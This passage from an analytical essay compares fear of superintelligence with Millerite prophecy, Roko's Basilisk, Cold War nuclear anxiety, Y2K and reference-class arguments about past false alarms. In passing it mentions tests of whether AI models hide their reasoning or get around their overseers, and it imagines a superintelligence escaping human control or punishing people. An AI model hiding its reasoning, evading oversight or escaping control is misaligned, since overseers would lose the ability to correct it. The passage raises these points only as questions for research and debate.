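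Beth Singler, who collected the tweets about being blessed by the algorithm, observed two groups of people who talk like this. One group was transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome suffering, ageing and death. About sixty people attended their two-day conference at an old British university. One speaker said there was a strong ethical duty to get rid of unpleasant experiences in all sentient beings. Others looked forward to descendants who would no longer be recognisably human and would leave the Earth. When Singler suggested that their search for the ultimate good sounded rather like talk of God, they strongly denied it.

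The other group was LessWrong, where in 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument that became known as Roko's Basilisk. It goes roughly like this:

1. A future superintelligence that wanted to do as much good as possible would want to exist as early as possible.
2. It would therefore have a reason to punish people who knew it could be built and didn't help.
3. It could punish even the dead, by recreating their minds in a simulation and tormenting them there.
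4. So anyone who has heard the argument has to help build the machine or risk the torment.

Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's basilisk on LessWrong and wrote that the post describing it had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. Other members noticed how much it resembled Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God in case hell is real, and some said they had already heard it in Sunday school.

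The Basilisk shows that people who pride themselves on their reasoning can arrive at a version of hell from secular ideas. It is weaker evidence about ordinary dread of superintelligence, because people who have that dread mostly expect death rather than eternal torment. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong members, 84 percent held no religious views, but only 30 percent came from families without religion. Most members could have absorbed religious ideas as children, though the same is true of most Americans.

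A resemblance can also arise without inheritance. Hughes found millennial hopes in India, China and Burma as well as in Europe. In one Buddhist scripture, people in the age of the coming Buddha will live for thousands of years and marry at 500 on average, and trees in the public squares will grant wishes. Kurzweil could want something similar without having read it, since people everywhere would like to live longer. Researchers could test the idea of inheritance by comparing people who grew up hearing about the end times with equally informed people who didn't. If Geraci is right about where the pattern comes from, the first group should find stories of AI doom and AI paradise more convincing.

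People who take the danger seriously have good answers to the comparison. The extinction they fear would not be part of a divine plan, a punishment for the wicked, or a lesson. Their argument also offers no assured salvation, which was the main thing that drew people to Miller.

They can add that their forecasts are conditional. Coxon saw a strong chance of the end unless development slowed soon. This differs from the Millerites' forecast, since they could do nothing to hasten or delay Christ's return. But prophecies can be conditional too. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the people repent, and God spares the city. Martin's message about the cancelled flood has the same form, and it shows the weakness of such forecasts, because the forecasters can say they prevented the disaster when nothing happens.

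The best protection against that is to make claims that people can check before the predicted end. Parts of the argument about AI can be checked this way. Researchers can test whether a model hides its reasoning or tries to get around the people overseeing it, and if careful tests kept finding that more capable models did this less, the case for fear would be weaker. Miller's followers could check his arithmetic, but they had to wait to find out whether Daniel's days meant years. AI researchers can't safely test the last step of their argument either, so they have only part of this advantage.

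### How millennial habits distort judgement

Hughes was more interested in how a fear's resemblance to religion affects people's thinking than in whether the resemblance exists. He described four habits to watch for: being too sure of utopia, being too sure of catastrophe, fatalism and messianism. Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will matter. Messianism is the conviction that one person, group or project has a unique role in bringing about the good outcome.

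His example of utopian optimism is Kurzweil, and his example of the opposite is Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued in 2000 that researchers should give up certain lines of work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology because their products could copy themselves. Yet in 2005 the two men jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome as a recipe for a weapon. By the following year, American government scientists had used the genome to develop a vaccine.

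Messianism is the easiest habit to recognise in AI. Coxon said that Anthropic raced ahead because it believed it was the only responsible lab, and if he is right, this is very close to what Hughes described. Fatalism is harder to judge. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, said he couldn't do anything to control AI, which sounds fatalistic but may accurately describe how little influence he has.

Hughes thought all four habits lead people to undervalue politics. Believers may also divide the world into friends and enemies, and regard those whose faith differs slightly from their own as the most dangerous. At the extreme they turn to violence, as the Aum Shinrikyo sect did in Japan. The warning about politics doesn't fit the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, because they wanted governments to act together, much as Hughes recommended.

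He wrote that great fear was entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis, and that one person sometimes does play a unique part in history. Apocalyptic worry can also be useful. He thought it helped to get old computer systems repaired before 2000, although the size and cost of the effort may not have been right. His list therefore can't be used to tell whether a fear is mistaken. It gives frightened people some questions to ask themselves, such as whether they have ignored other possible outcomes, and hopeful people should ask them too.

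### What Americans believe about the end

Historians can describe only the movements that left records. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on living people, using six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then a survey of 1,409 American adults. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

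Nearly a third of the Americans surveyed thought the world would end within their lifetime, which is in line with older results. Torres (2017) cites a 2010 Pew Research Center poll in which 41 percent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet. So the survey doesn't show that nearly a third of Americans expect human extinction, let alone extinction by AI.

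The researchers' questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, measures five beliefs about the end of the world: how close it is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much personal control the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and rated how severe it was and how much of it they could tolerate. Participants also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) and UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* report most of the results, and Billet described the personal control result to DW.

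| Belief about the end | What went with it |
|---|---|
| It is close | Seeing the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme measures |
| Humans will cause it | Seeing the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme measures |
| A divine force will cause it | Less support for extreme measures |
| One has a personal part to play in it | More tolerance of threats that distress others, among people who also expect a utopia afterwards |
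| It will be good | More tolerance of the risk, but also more support for extreme measures |

The last result puzzled the researchers, since one might expect people who welcome the end to let it come. Perhaps some of them think fighting evil is part of the plan. The links remained after the researchers accounted for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

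The data are correlational, so they can't show that a belief about the end changes how people see a risk. The influence could easily run the other way, because someone already alarmed by nuclear weapons or AI has a reason to think the end is near. Billet says in the UBC Psychology release that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to act, but in his own survey the people who thought the end was close wanted more action.

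The evidence about AI in particular is limited. Each person answered questions about only one of the five risks, so only about 280 people answered about technology, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. With so few people, a correlation weaker than about 0.12 is hard to tell from chance.

The scale is still useful for distinguishing between kinds of people who expect the end. Miller would have scored high on closeness and divine cause and called the end very good. Hutchinson would probably score fairly high on closeness too, but she would say that humans are the cause and the end would be terrible. In the survey, evangelical Protestants and Muslims were more like Miller in their views on divine cause and whether the end would be good. Nonreligious people mostly shared Hutchinson's view on both, but they felt the end was less imminent than religious people did. A secular researcher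 who expects extinction by 2030 therefore has an unusual combination of beliefs, and surveys of the general public are a poor way to learn how such people think.

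## Comparison with Cold War nuclear fear

In 1982, more than a third of American high-school seniors agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetimes. So the belief that people will soon destroy themselves with their own inventions was fairly common among the young long before anyone worried much about AI. Psychologists had been studying nuclear anxiety since the early 1960s, and they saw it rise and then fade. It is too early to know whether dread about superintelligence will do the same.

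### What children and teenagers told researchers

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Sibylle Escalona asked about 300 children what the world might be like in ten years. She didn't mention the bomb, but around 70 percent of them brought up nuclear weapons or a devastating war. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, another psychologist, Milton Schwebel, asked about 3,000 students directly whether they thought there would be a war and whether they cared, and most said they did. Escalona's result is stronger evidence that children were already thinking about war, because they raised the subject unprompted, but it doesn't show how much they feared it.

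Researchers then mostly left the subject alone until the late 1970s, according to *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986). Between 1978 and 1980, the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to 1,143 students in three American cities. Most were concerned about some aspect of the threat, and a number were afraid. They had learned about it more from the media and school than from their parents. One wrote that the threat "has shown me how stupid some adults can be." Beardslee calls the results preliminary because he and Mack did not choose the students systematically and asked only about nuclear matters, so the students could tell what the researchers were interested in.

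The best evidence comes from Monitoring the Future, the University of Michigan's yearly survey of high-school seniors. Jerald Bachman and his colleagues asked students at about 130 randomly selected schools across the country how often they worried about several national problems. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2 percent in 1976 to 31.2 percent in 1982, while the share who never worried about it fell from 19.9 percent to 4.6 percent. Girls' answers changed about as much.

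The share of teenagers who said they worried about nuclear war depended heavily on the question they were asked, as was later true of AI researchers and their worries about AI. When Daniel Offer's team asked 356 students around Chicago what problems faced the world, about a fifth mentioned nuclear issues, including nuclear energy. At about the same time, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave 913 Californian students a list of twenty possible worries, and 58 percent said they were worried or very worried about nuclear war. Nuclear war ranked third, after a parent's death and bad grades.

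Prompting doesn't explain all the fear, though. In Finland, which had a long border with the Soviet Union, Tytti Solantaus and her colleagues asked 6,851 young people for their three main fears in a health survey. War was by far the most common answer, given by 81 percent.

A few researchers asked what the fear was like. All 31 Boston-area teenagers in one set of interviews said nuclear weapons affected their lives every day. Some planned to move away from the cities and a few had decided not to have children. These teenagers seem to have felt the kind of dread Michelle Hutchinson describes, but 31 people are too few to show how common it was. Beardslee found no study that had shown serious psychiatric harm from the nuclear threat, and no large study that had looked for it.

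### Whether only activists' children were afraid

Robert Coles, a psychiatrist known for his long interviews with children, thought the researchers had mistaken one group's fear for everyone's. In his experience, the young people who were deeply concerned nearly all had upper-class parents involved in the antinuclear movement, while poorer children had other things to worry about. He also suspected some young people were pretending to be afraid.

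Coles didn't report how many children he interviewed or how he chose them, and the surveys mostly contradict him about class. In the 1982 survey of seniors, 46 percent of black students and 34 percent of white students expected annihilation in their lifetimes, and students who weren't planning to go to college were more pessimistic than those who were. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high-school students in New Jersey, found similar answers across economic backgrounds. The most direct evidence on the claim about activist families comes from a survey of more than a thousand students in Toronto, where those who felt fear almost every day were no more likely than the others to have politically active parents and tended to come from poorer homes.

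Coles made a stronger point when he observed that youngsters carried on with their usual activities. A teenager who expects annihilation may still spend most of the day worrying about money or a boyfriend, and a questionnaire won't reveal that. Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn went further in their 1985 article *Terrorizing Children*, accusing the political left of frightening children and researchers of planting the fear with their questions. The unprompted answers Escalona collected in the 1960s count against the second charge.

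Critics of AI safety researchers similarly complain that the researchers' fear belongs to one Californian subculture. Surveys of the general public can test such claims. Surveys on nuclear fear showed that it had spread well beyond activist homes, though they couldn't show where it started.

### Concern and despair

In 1986 the psychologist Michael Newcomb published the Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire, which he had given to 722 young adults. Its fifteen statements are grouped into four components: nuclear concern, support for nuclear power and weapons, fear of the future, and denial. Some statements come close to existential dread, such as those about feeling depressed by the threat of war or reluctant to bring up a child because of it. Others concern the cost of nuclear power stations. Newcomb found that people with more nuclear anxiety tended to be more depressed, use more drugs and be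 less satisfied with their lives. The anxiety may have caused their unhappiness or resulted from it.

Other studies seemed to show the opposite. Among the students Goldenring and Doctor surveyed, the most worried scored better on self-esteem and adjustment and were more hopeful that a war could be prevented. In Toronto, the more fearful students thought more about their own futures and felt they had more political influence.

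*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* offers a way to reconcile these findings. It used answers from the Michigan survey to measure concern about nuclear war separately from despair over it, and the two barely correlated. Concerned students tended to be interested in government and to believe they could influence it, while despairing students tended to have low self-esteem, feel alienated from politics and show signs of poor mental health. The study concludes that "nuclear anxiety" is too much of a mixture to support reliable conclusions about politics or mental health.

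Psychologists who measure AI anxiety risk repeating this mistake. Lila Ibrahim, the Google DeepMind executive who asks whether enough is being done, sounds concerned in this sense, while a student who has stopped planning for life after 2030 sounds closer to despair. If a scale gives both the same score, researchers will probably learn little from it about how fear of AI relates to mental health.

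### Why most adults did nothing

In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the evidence on adults and found that their beliefs about nuclear war were horrific, but that they showed relatively little feeling about it and took relatively little action. Her parallel chapter, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), gives the figures, drawn from more than fifty studies of Americans.

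In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. They imagined ruined cities and empty land more often than injured people. About 70 percent thought their own chances of surviving were poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. Yet the typical adult seldom worried about nuclear war. About 77 percent supported a nuclear weapons freeze by both superpowers, but most people didn't write a letter, sign a petition or give money.

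Fiske compares the public to a friend who has cancer and about a one in three chance of dying from it. The friend seldom thinks about it and goes on with her normal life. Some people call her brave, and others say she is in denial.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton would have leaned towards denial. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, many of whom described how they stopped feeling anything while surrounded by the dead. He called this psychic numbing, and later argued that people who had never been near a nuclear explosion did something similar. His argument goes roughly like this:

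1. People know that a nuclear war could kill everyone they love.
2. They can't bear to imagine it for long, and they see nothing they could do about it.
3. They withdraw their feelings and attention from it.
4. Having stopped imagining the war, they also stop looking for ways to prevent it.

On this view, a calm public is a sign of how terrible the threat is. Lifton wanted people to face the images they were avoiding.

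Fiske explained the public's inaction more simply. Most people paid little attention to politics and did almost nothing beyond voting, if that. They also doubted that anything they did would affect the arms race. If they were right, their inaction was not irrational. She warned psychologists against assuming that everyone felt the same urgency they did and must be suppressing it.

Fiske's account is easier to test than numbing, because researchers can ask people whether they think their actions would matter, while numbing is hard to tell from ordinary calm. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, by Greg Diamond and Bachman, found that young people tended to tell themselves war was not imminent, rather than becoming fatalistic. That could be a defence, or just what they believed. The evidence doesn't show that numbing explains why a whole country was calm, though it surely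 happens to some people.

The American public seems to be responding to AI much as it did to the threat of nuclear war. Most Americans say they are concerned about human survival, but few rank AI among the top political issues. Americans paid about as little attention to nuclear war, even though they thought it might well kill them, so their inattention to AI need not mean they are numb, though some may be.

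### What "The Day After" changed

On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. More than 80 million Americans watched it. Activists hoped it would turn the country against nuclear weapons, and defenders of the arms build-up feared it would. Dozens of researchers set out to measure its effects.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes nationwide telephone surveys of randomly chosen people, held before and after the film *The Day After* on the night of its broadcast. The researchers also counted messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views on armaments or nuclear war, and no new movement followed. The one surprise was that the film helped President Reagan, as people rallied round the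 flag.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found more change by asking more personal questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of survival lower and had less desire to survive. They also felt less able to help prevent a war, but were more likely to say they intended to do something about it.

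The two studies mostly agree, because people can feel worse about nuclear war without changing their minds about missiles. Fiske, summarising the early research, reported that study after study found no effect on policy preferences. She also reported essentially no change in how likely people thought war was or in whether they believed they could influence it, while Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in both. Different samples and questions might explain the disagreement, but the effect on these two beliefs remains uncertain.

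Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film, so the publicity around it probably mattered at least as much as the film itself. Other news could also have contributed, since the first American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany that week. The extra thinking about nuclear war faded within several weeks. People rang antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information.

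Later writers have made larger claims for the film. In *The Day After* (2023), David Craig argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy." Reagan had watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He added, in a passage quoted by Mental Floss, that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. Although the entry is good evidence that the film upset him, it does little to show that the film changed his mind, since deterrence was already his policy.

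Craig's claim is about one unusually powerful viewer, and it could be true even though the film changed few other people's views. It doesn't support the more popular idea that the film changed public opinion. If Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic worked in the same way, it made many people think about extinction for a few weeks but left most of their opinions about AI policy unchanged. A reporter can't tell from the view counts on Coxon's posts whether that happened.

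### Fear's part in the nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote its founding proposal in 1980. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in most of the states where it was on the ballot.

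The timing suggests that fear helped the nuclear freeze movement grow, because high-school seniors were increasingly worried about nuclear war in the same years. But the movement's marches and ballot campaigns also put nuclear war in the news, so it may have caused some of the worry. Agreement with the movement's aim can't explain why it took off when it did, because most Americans, according to Fiske, had supported a freeze in some form since 1945.

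Studies of individual activists are more informative. In these studies, activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and pictured it in more detail than other people did. They were sometimes more worried and angrier than average, but less hopeless. They believed citizens could influence the government, and many had been active in other causes. Their friends and families tended to support them.

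Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought a nuclear war was fairly likely, but they did not report being worried. They believed that nobody could prevent the war but that they could survive it, while the activists believed that people could prevent it but not survive it. Evidently, thinking the danger was real didn't determine what people did about it, which depended a great deal on what they thought they could achieve.

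Some activists tried to recruit people with "bombing run" talks, which described what a nuclear explosion would do to the audience's own city. *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that these talks numbed many listeners and that activists should also appeal to anger, love and hope. The article was advice to campaigners, and its argument fits the finding that despair was associated with political alienation, but it does not prove that the talks backfired.

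Fear probably motivated people who already thought they could do something, and motivated others much less. The evidence is largely correlational, so people might have become activists because they felt effective, or come to feel effective through activism. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, Astrid Kause, a psychologist who has reviewed the field, says there is still little research on what drives nuclear activism.

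### How the fear faded

Worry about nuclear war fell steeply as the Cold War ended. In the Michigan survey, 69.4 percent of the class of 1984 said they worried about it often or sometimes, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems* (1996). Of the eleven problems on the list, only crime and violence worried more of them. The share who worried about nuclear war fell to 45.1 percent in 1990 and 21.6 percent in 1996, when it ranked second from last. This was not part of a general decline in worry, since worry about pollution rose from 49.1 percent to 62.9 percent over the same period, and worry about race relations rose even more.

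About 12,300 nuclear weapons still existed in 2025, according to *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). That was far fewer than in the 1980s but easily enough for a catastrophe. Students seem to have worried less because the two governments were getting on better and war looked less likely.

Psychologists also lost interest in nuclear fear. Kause and colleagues searched for studies of how people responded to nuclear weapons since the Cold War, and only 256 of the 18,505 results were suitable. Almost none of those came from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Abanoub Riad of Masaryk University had to adapt questions from the 1980s to measure nuclear anxiety among Czech students. About 40 percent of the nearly 600 students felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war and thought it very possible in their lifetimes.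 Nuclear fear can evidently return when the news changes, though Riad surveyed the students only once and had no earlier figure for comparison.

It is harder to imagine what would end the fear of superintelligence in the same way. Better relations between the United States and China would make a reckless race less likely, but they would not reassure someone who thinks a sufficiently capable system could escape everyone's control. An agreement not to build such a system might be reassuring if people believed governments could enforce it.

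### How the bomb differs from superintelligence

People who feared the bomb knew that it worked, because it had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Survivors could describe it, and filmmakers could show it. People who fear superintelligence have no such event to point to, so they rely on arguments, or on films like *The Terminator*. Human extinction by nuclear war was also a prediction, though, and scientists disputed how much of humanity would survive. A sceptic in 1983 could doubt that prediction, but not that the weapons worked. Superintelligence has not been built, so a sceptic today can also doubt that it is possible.

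Nuclear weapons also belonged to known governments, so protesters knew whom to blame, and voters could remove some of the people in charge. AI companies are identifiable too, which is why Coxon could accuse two of them. But who owns an AI system matters less if it acts on its own, since its makers might be unable to stop it even if they wanted to. Nuclear fear included some of this fear of losing control. Half of the New Jersey students were anxious about an accidental war.

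Deterrence reassured some people. A leader who launched a nuclear attack could expect one in return, so even a ruthless government had a motive to hold back. It is unclear what anyone could threaten a superintelligence with, or whether a threat would work on something that could outplan the people making it. Deterrence was also a reason to keep building the weapons people feared, as Reagan's diary suggests. Some AI companies similarly argue that they must build dangerous systems because less careful rivals will.

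The biggest difference in everyday life may be that companies sell AI as a benefit. Governments promoted nuclear power too, which is partly why Newcomb asked about power stations, but people didn't use nuclear weapons in their daily lives. A person who dreads superintelligence may have to work all day with less capable AI. That could sustain the fear or reduce it, and we can't tell which from studies of nuclear anxiety. People who fear AI can also hope to benefit from it. Jonathan Liu, the startup founder, can hope for utopia from the technology he thinks might kill him. Most supporters of the bomb hoped that nobody would use it, though not all did. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) cites research in which people who favoured harsh punishment at home were also more willing to use nuclear weapons against an adversary.

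In both cases, some of the people who knew the technology best were among the most frightened. Eugene Rabinowitch, who worked on the bomb during the Second World War and then became an activist, reported a vision of skyscrapers crashing down under a flaming sky. But most of the public warnings from the bomb's makers came after it was used. Coxon and his colleagues are warning about something that doesn't exist yet, which makes their claims harder to check but leaves more time to act on them.

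### The three fears side by side

Nobody has asked Millerites, Americans of the early 1980s and people who dread superintelligence the same questions, so the entries below are judgements about typical members of each group. They use the five end-of-world beliefs from the survey by Billet and colleagues.

| | Millenarian expectation (the Millerites) | Nuclear fear (Americans, early 1980s) | Dread of superintelligence |
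|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Very close, with a date | Possible within a lifetime, but for most people not imminent | Often within a decade or two, seldom with a date |
| Human cause | No | Yes, by decision or accident | Yes, people would build the system, though it might then act on its own |
| Divine cause | Yes | No for most, though some evangelicals saw nuclear war in biblical prophecy | No |
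| Personal control | None over the event, only over one's own readiness | Low for most people, higher among activists | Low for most people, higher for some who build AI or campaign about it |
| Good or bad | Good for the faithful | Bad | Bad, though the same technology might bring great benefits |
| Type of evidence | Scripture and arithmetic | Two destroyed cities, weapons tests and known arsenals, with extinction itself a prediction | Arguments, forecasts and the behaviour of today's models |
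| Who raises the alarm | Preachers and lay readers of the Bible | Scientists, including some who built the bomb, along with doctors and peace activists | AI researchers, including many still building it, some company heads and safety groups |

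## Whether past false alarms count against the fear

William Miller was wrong about 1844. The American high-school seniors who in 1982 expected annihilation within their lifetimes are now about 62 and mostly alive. Many people conclude that dread of superintelligence is one more false alarm. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. People have often predicted the end of the world.
2. They have always been wrong.
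3. The fear of superintelligence resembles their fears.
4. So it is probably wrong too.

The first premise is true, though people tend to overcount the false alarms. Some of the supposed predictions were only probabilities, and someone who put the chance of nuclear war at one in three was not wrong just because no war came. Other people predicted mass death rather than extinction, and mass death has happened many times, as in the Black Death and the Second World War.

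A shorter version of the argument is that people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. This single example shows almost nothing, because everyone already knew that some worries don't come true. Coffee is also a poor example, because kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did plot in them before the French Revolution.

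Some people who warn about AI argue in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. The story is a fair warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, though experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

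People who mention coffee may have in mind a longer list of needless panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people also took many dangers seriously too late, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Past panics support a rule of thumb for discounting new fears only if needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and nobody seems to have counted either.

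### Nobody outlives a correct prediction

The second premise would be true no matter how good people were at predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. This is an observation selection effect, which arises when people can observe only the outcomes they survive.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom applied the idea to cosmic disasters. Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, but this doesn't show that such disasters are rare. Even if they sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone who asked the question would be living on a planet that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date Earth formed, which doesn't depend on its later survival. If disasters were frequent, nearly all civilisations would arise on planets that formed early, and Earth formed rather late, about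 nine billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated that natural disasters permanently sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. This limit does not cover disasters that people cause with new technology.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that historical records make people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). In one of his examples, a man seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. He learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet.

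Teruji Thomas argues that humanity's survival is also evidence that fatal disasters are rare, because a long history without one is more likely if they are. This holds even though nobody could have observed the alternative. His argument seems right, since someone who has survived a hundred rounds of Russian roulette should suspect that the gun is empty.

On this view, the record of failed predictions counts against the prophets. Suppose 100 people had each predicted extinction on a different date, using a method that was right one time in ten. The chance of humanity surviving all 100 dates would be 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Since humanity is still here, the method was almost certainly right much less often than one time in ten.

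So observation selection is no defense of Miller. But humanity's survival is weak evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has built one yet.

### The year-2000 bug

A prediction can also fail because people act on it. The usual example is the year-2000 bug, or Y2K. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s many people feared that power, banking and air traffic systems would all fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs, and few serious problems followed.

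*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concludes that the roughly $100 billion the United States spent on Y2K repairs was necessary. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) makes the engineers' case. Thomas had led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, so he was well informed but had also profited from the alarm. When a Swedish nuclear utility tested its reactor's computers by setting them forward to 1 January 2000, the reactor shut down. Repairers missed some errors elsewhere. Software used in nine British hospitals got women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome.

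In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious trouble. Quiggin adds that people could have foreseen this, because a leading consultancy had expected about a third of the failures to occur during 1999, and no critical system was reported to have failed that year.

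Defenders reply that the late starters benefited from everyone else's work. According to Martyn Thomas, suppliers had already corrected many products, and better tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* also credits software patches that went out worldwide. Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia shouldn't have waited as Italy did. But according to figures Thomas quotes, Italy still spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, half the American level.

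The senators found the lack of trouble abroad "somewhat surprising". They also reported that tests in late 1999 had cut the expected failure rate for chips built into equipment from 2 or 3 percent to 0.001 percent. So Y2K is a bad example of a groundless fear, because the bug was real and the repairs prevented real failures. It is also not a very good example of experts saving civilisation, since the collapse that people feared was probably never likely.

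Quiggin thought most organisations should have waited for something to break and then fixed it. Whether people could do that with superintelligence is one of the main disagreements among experts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares what Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy said in separate interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun said that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy argued, in effect, that this history covers only mistakes people could recover from, and that there is no second chance after extinction.

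### Which past cases to compare

The third premise is that this fear resembles the earlier ones, but any two things are alike in some respect. Forecasters call the past cases they use for comparison a reference class, and the choice of class can determine the forecast.

No religious prophecy of the end of the world has come true, and some critics think predictions of an AI apocalypse belong in the same class. They point out that people who make these predictions, like evangelicals who expect the end times, foresee a sudden break with history and can't show a record of accurate forecasts. Climate scientists can, since most of their early models got the rate of warming about right. AI researchers, by contrast, have often fallen short of expectations. In 1973 a British report found that they had achieved far less than they had hoped, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project ended in 1992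 after spending about $850 million and achieving little.

AI researchers have often predicted capable machines too early, which is a good reason to distrust their dates. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because machines did eventually become capable.

Warnings from scientists have a better record than prophecies. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a harmless activity or exaggerated a minor risk. Only four were false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third were real risks, and scientists had not settled another third.

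Hansen and Tickner found only 4 false alarms among 88 cases, but this doesn't show how often scientific warnings are false. They counted a warning as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it, which excluded the claims that the measles vaccine causes autism and that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. The 88 cases were also a list of alleged false alarms, not a fair sample of warnings. The study does show that people who collect false alarms are often mistaken about them.

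New technologies are a third possible class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the chance that AI at or above human level would cause extinction by 2070, using several kinds of past case. These are some of his averages:

| Reference class | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far, judged by their worst accidents | 0.07% |
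| Consumer products with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Species that met a newly dominant one, such as large animals when humans arrived | 6.7% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. Even within one class, small decisions change the estimate a great deal. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate for inventions comes from a formula that allows for events nobody has seen yet. With no extinctions after *n* threatening inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Counting 9 such inventions gives 5 percent, and counting 99 gives 0.5 percent.

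Freitas-Groff concluded that reasonable starting estimates of the risk range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is too wide to settle the argument, but it weakens claims that history makes the risk negligible or doom likely.

### How much a resemblance should lower the odds

A fear's resemblance to past scares is evidence against the fear only if unfounded fears are more likely than well-founded ones to resemble those scares. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is.

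Suppose someone gives the fear a 10 percent chance of being well founded, or odds of 1 to 9, before considering past scares. Suppose also that 60 percent of unfounded fears and 50 percent of well-founded ones would resemble past scares this closely. The resemblance is then 1.2 times as likely if the fear is unfounded. Multiplying the 9 by 1.2 gives odds of 1 to 10.8, a probability of about 8.5 percent.

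If the figures were 90 percent and 30 percent, the ratio would be 3, the odds would become 1 to 27 and the probability would fall to about 3.6 percent. The ratio would have to be more than 11 for the probability to fall below 1 percent.

So the argument depends on which features the fear of superintelligence shares with past false alarms. Every warning of extinction, true or false, is about the end of the world and frightens people, so those features barely help distinguish false warnings from true ones. A date worked out from scripture would be very strong evidence of a false alarm, but nobody at the AI companies is using one. It would also be fairly strong evidence if a forecaster kept postponing the end without giving a reason.

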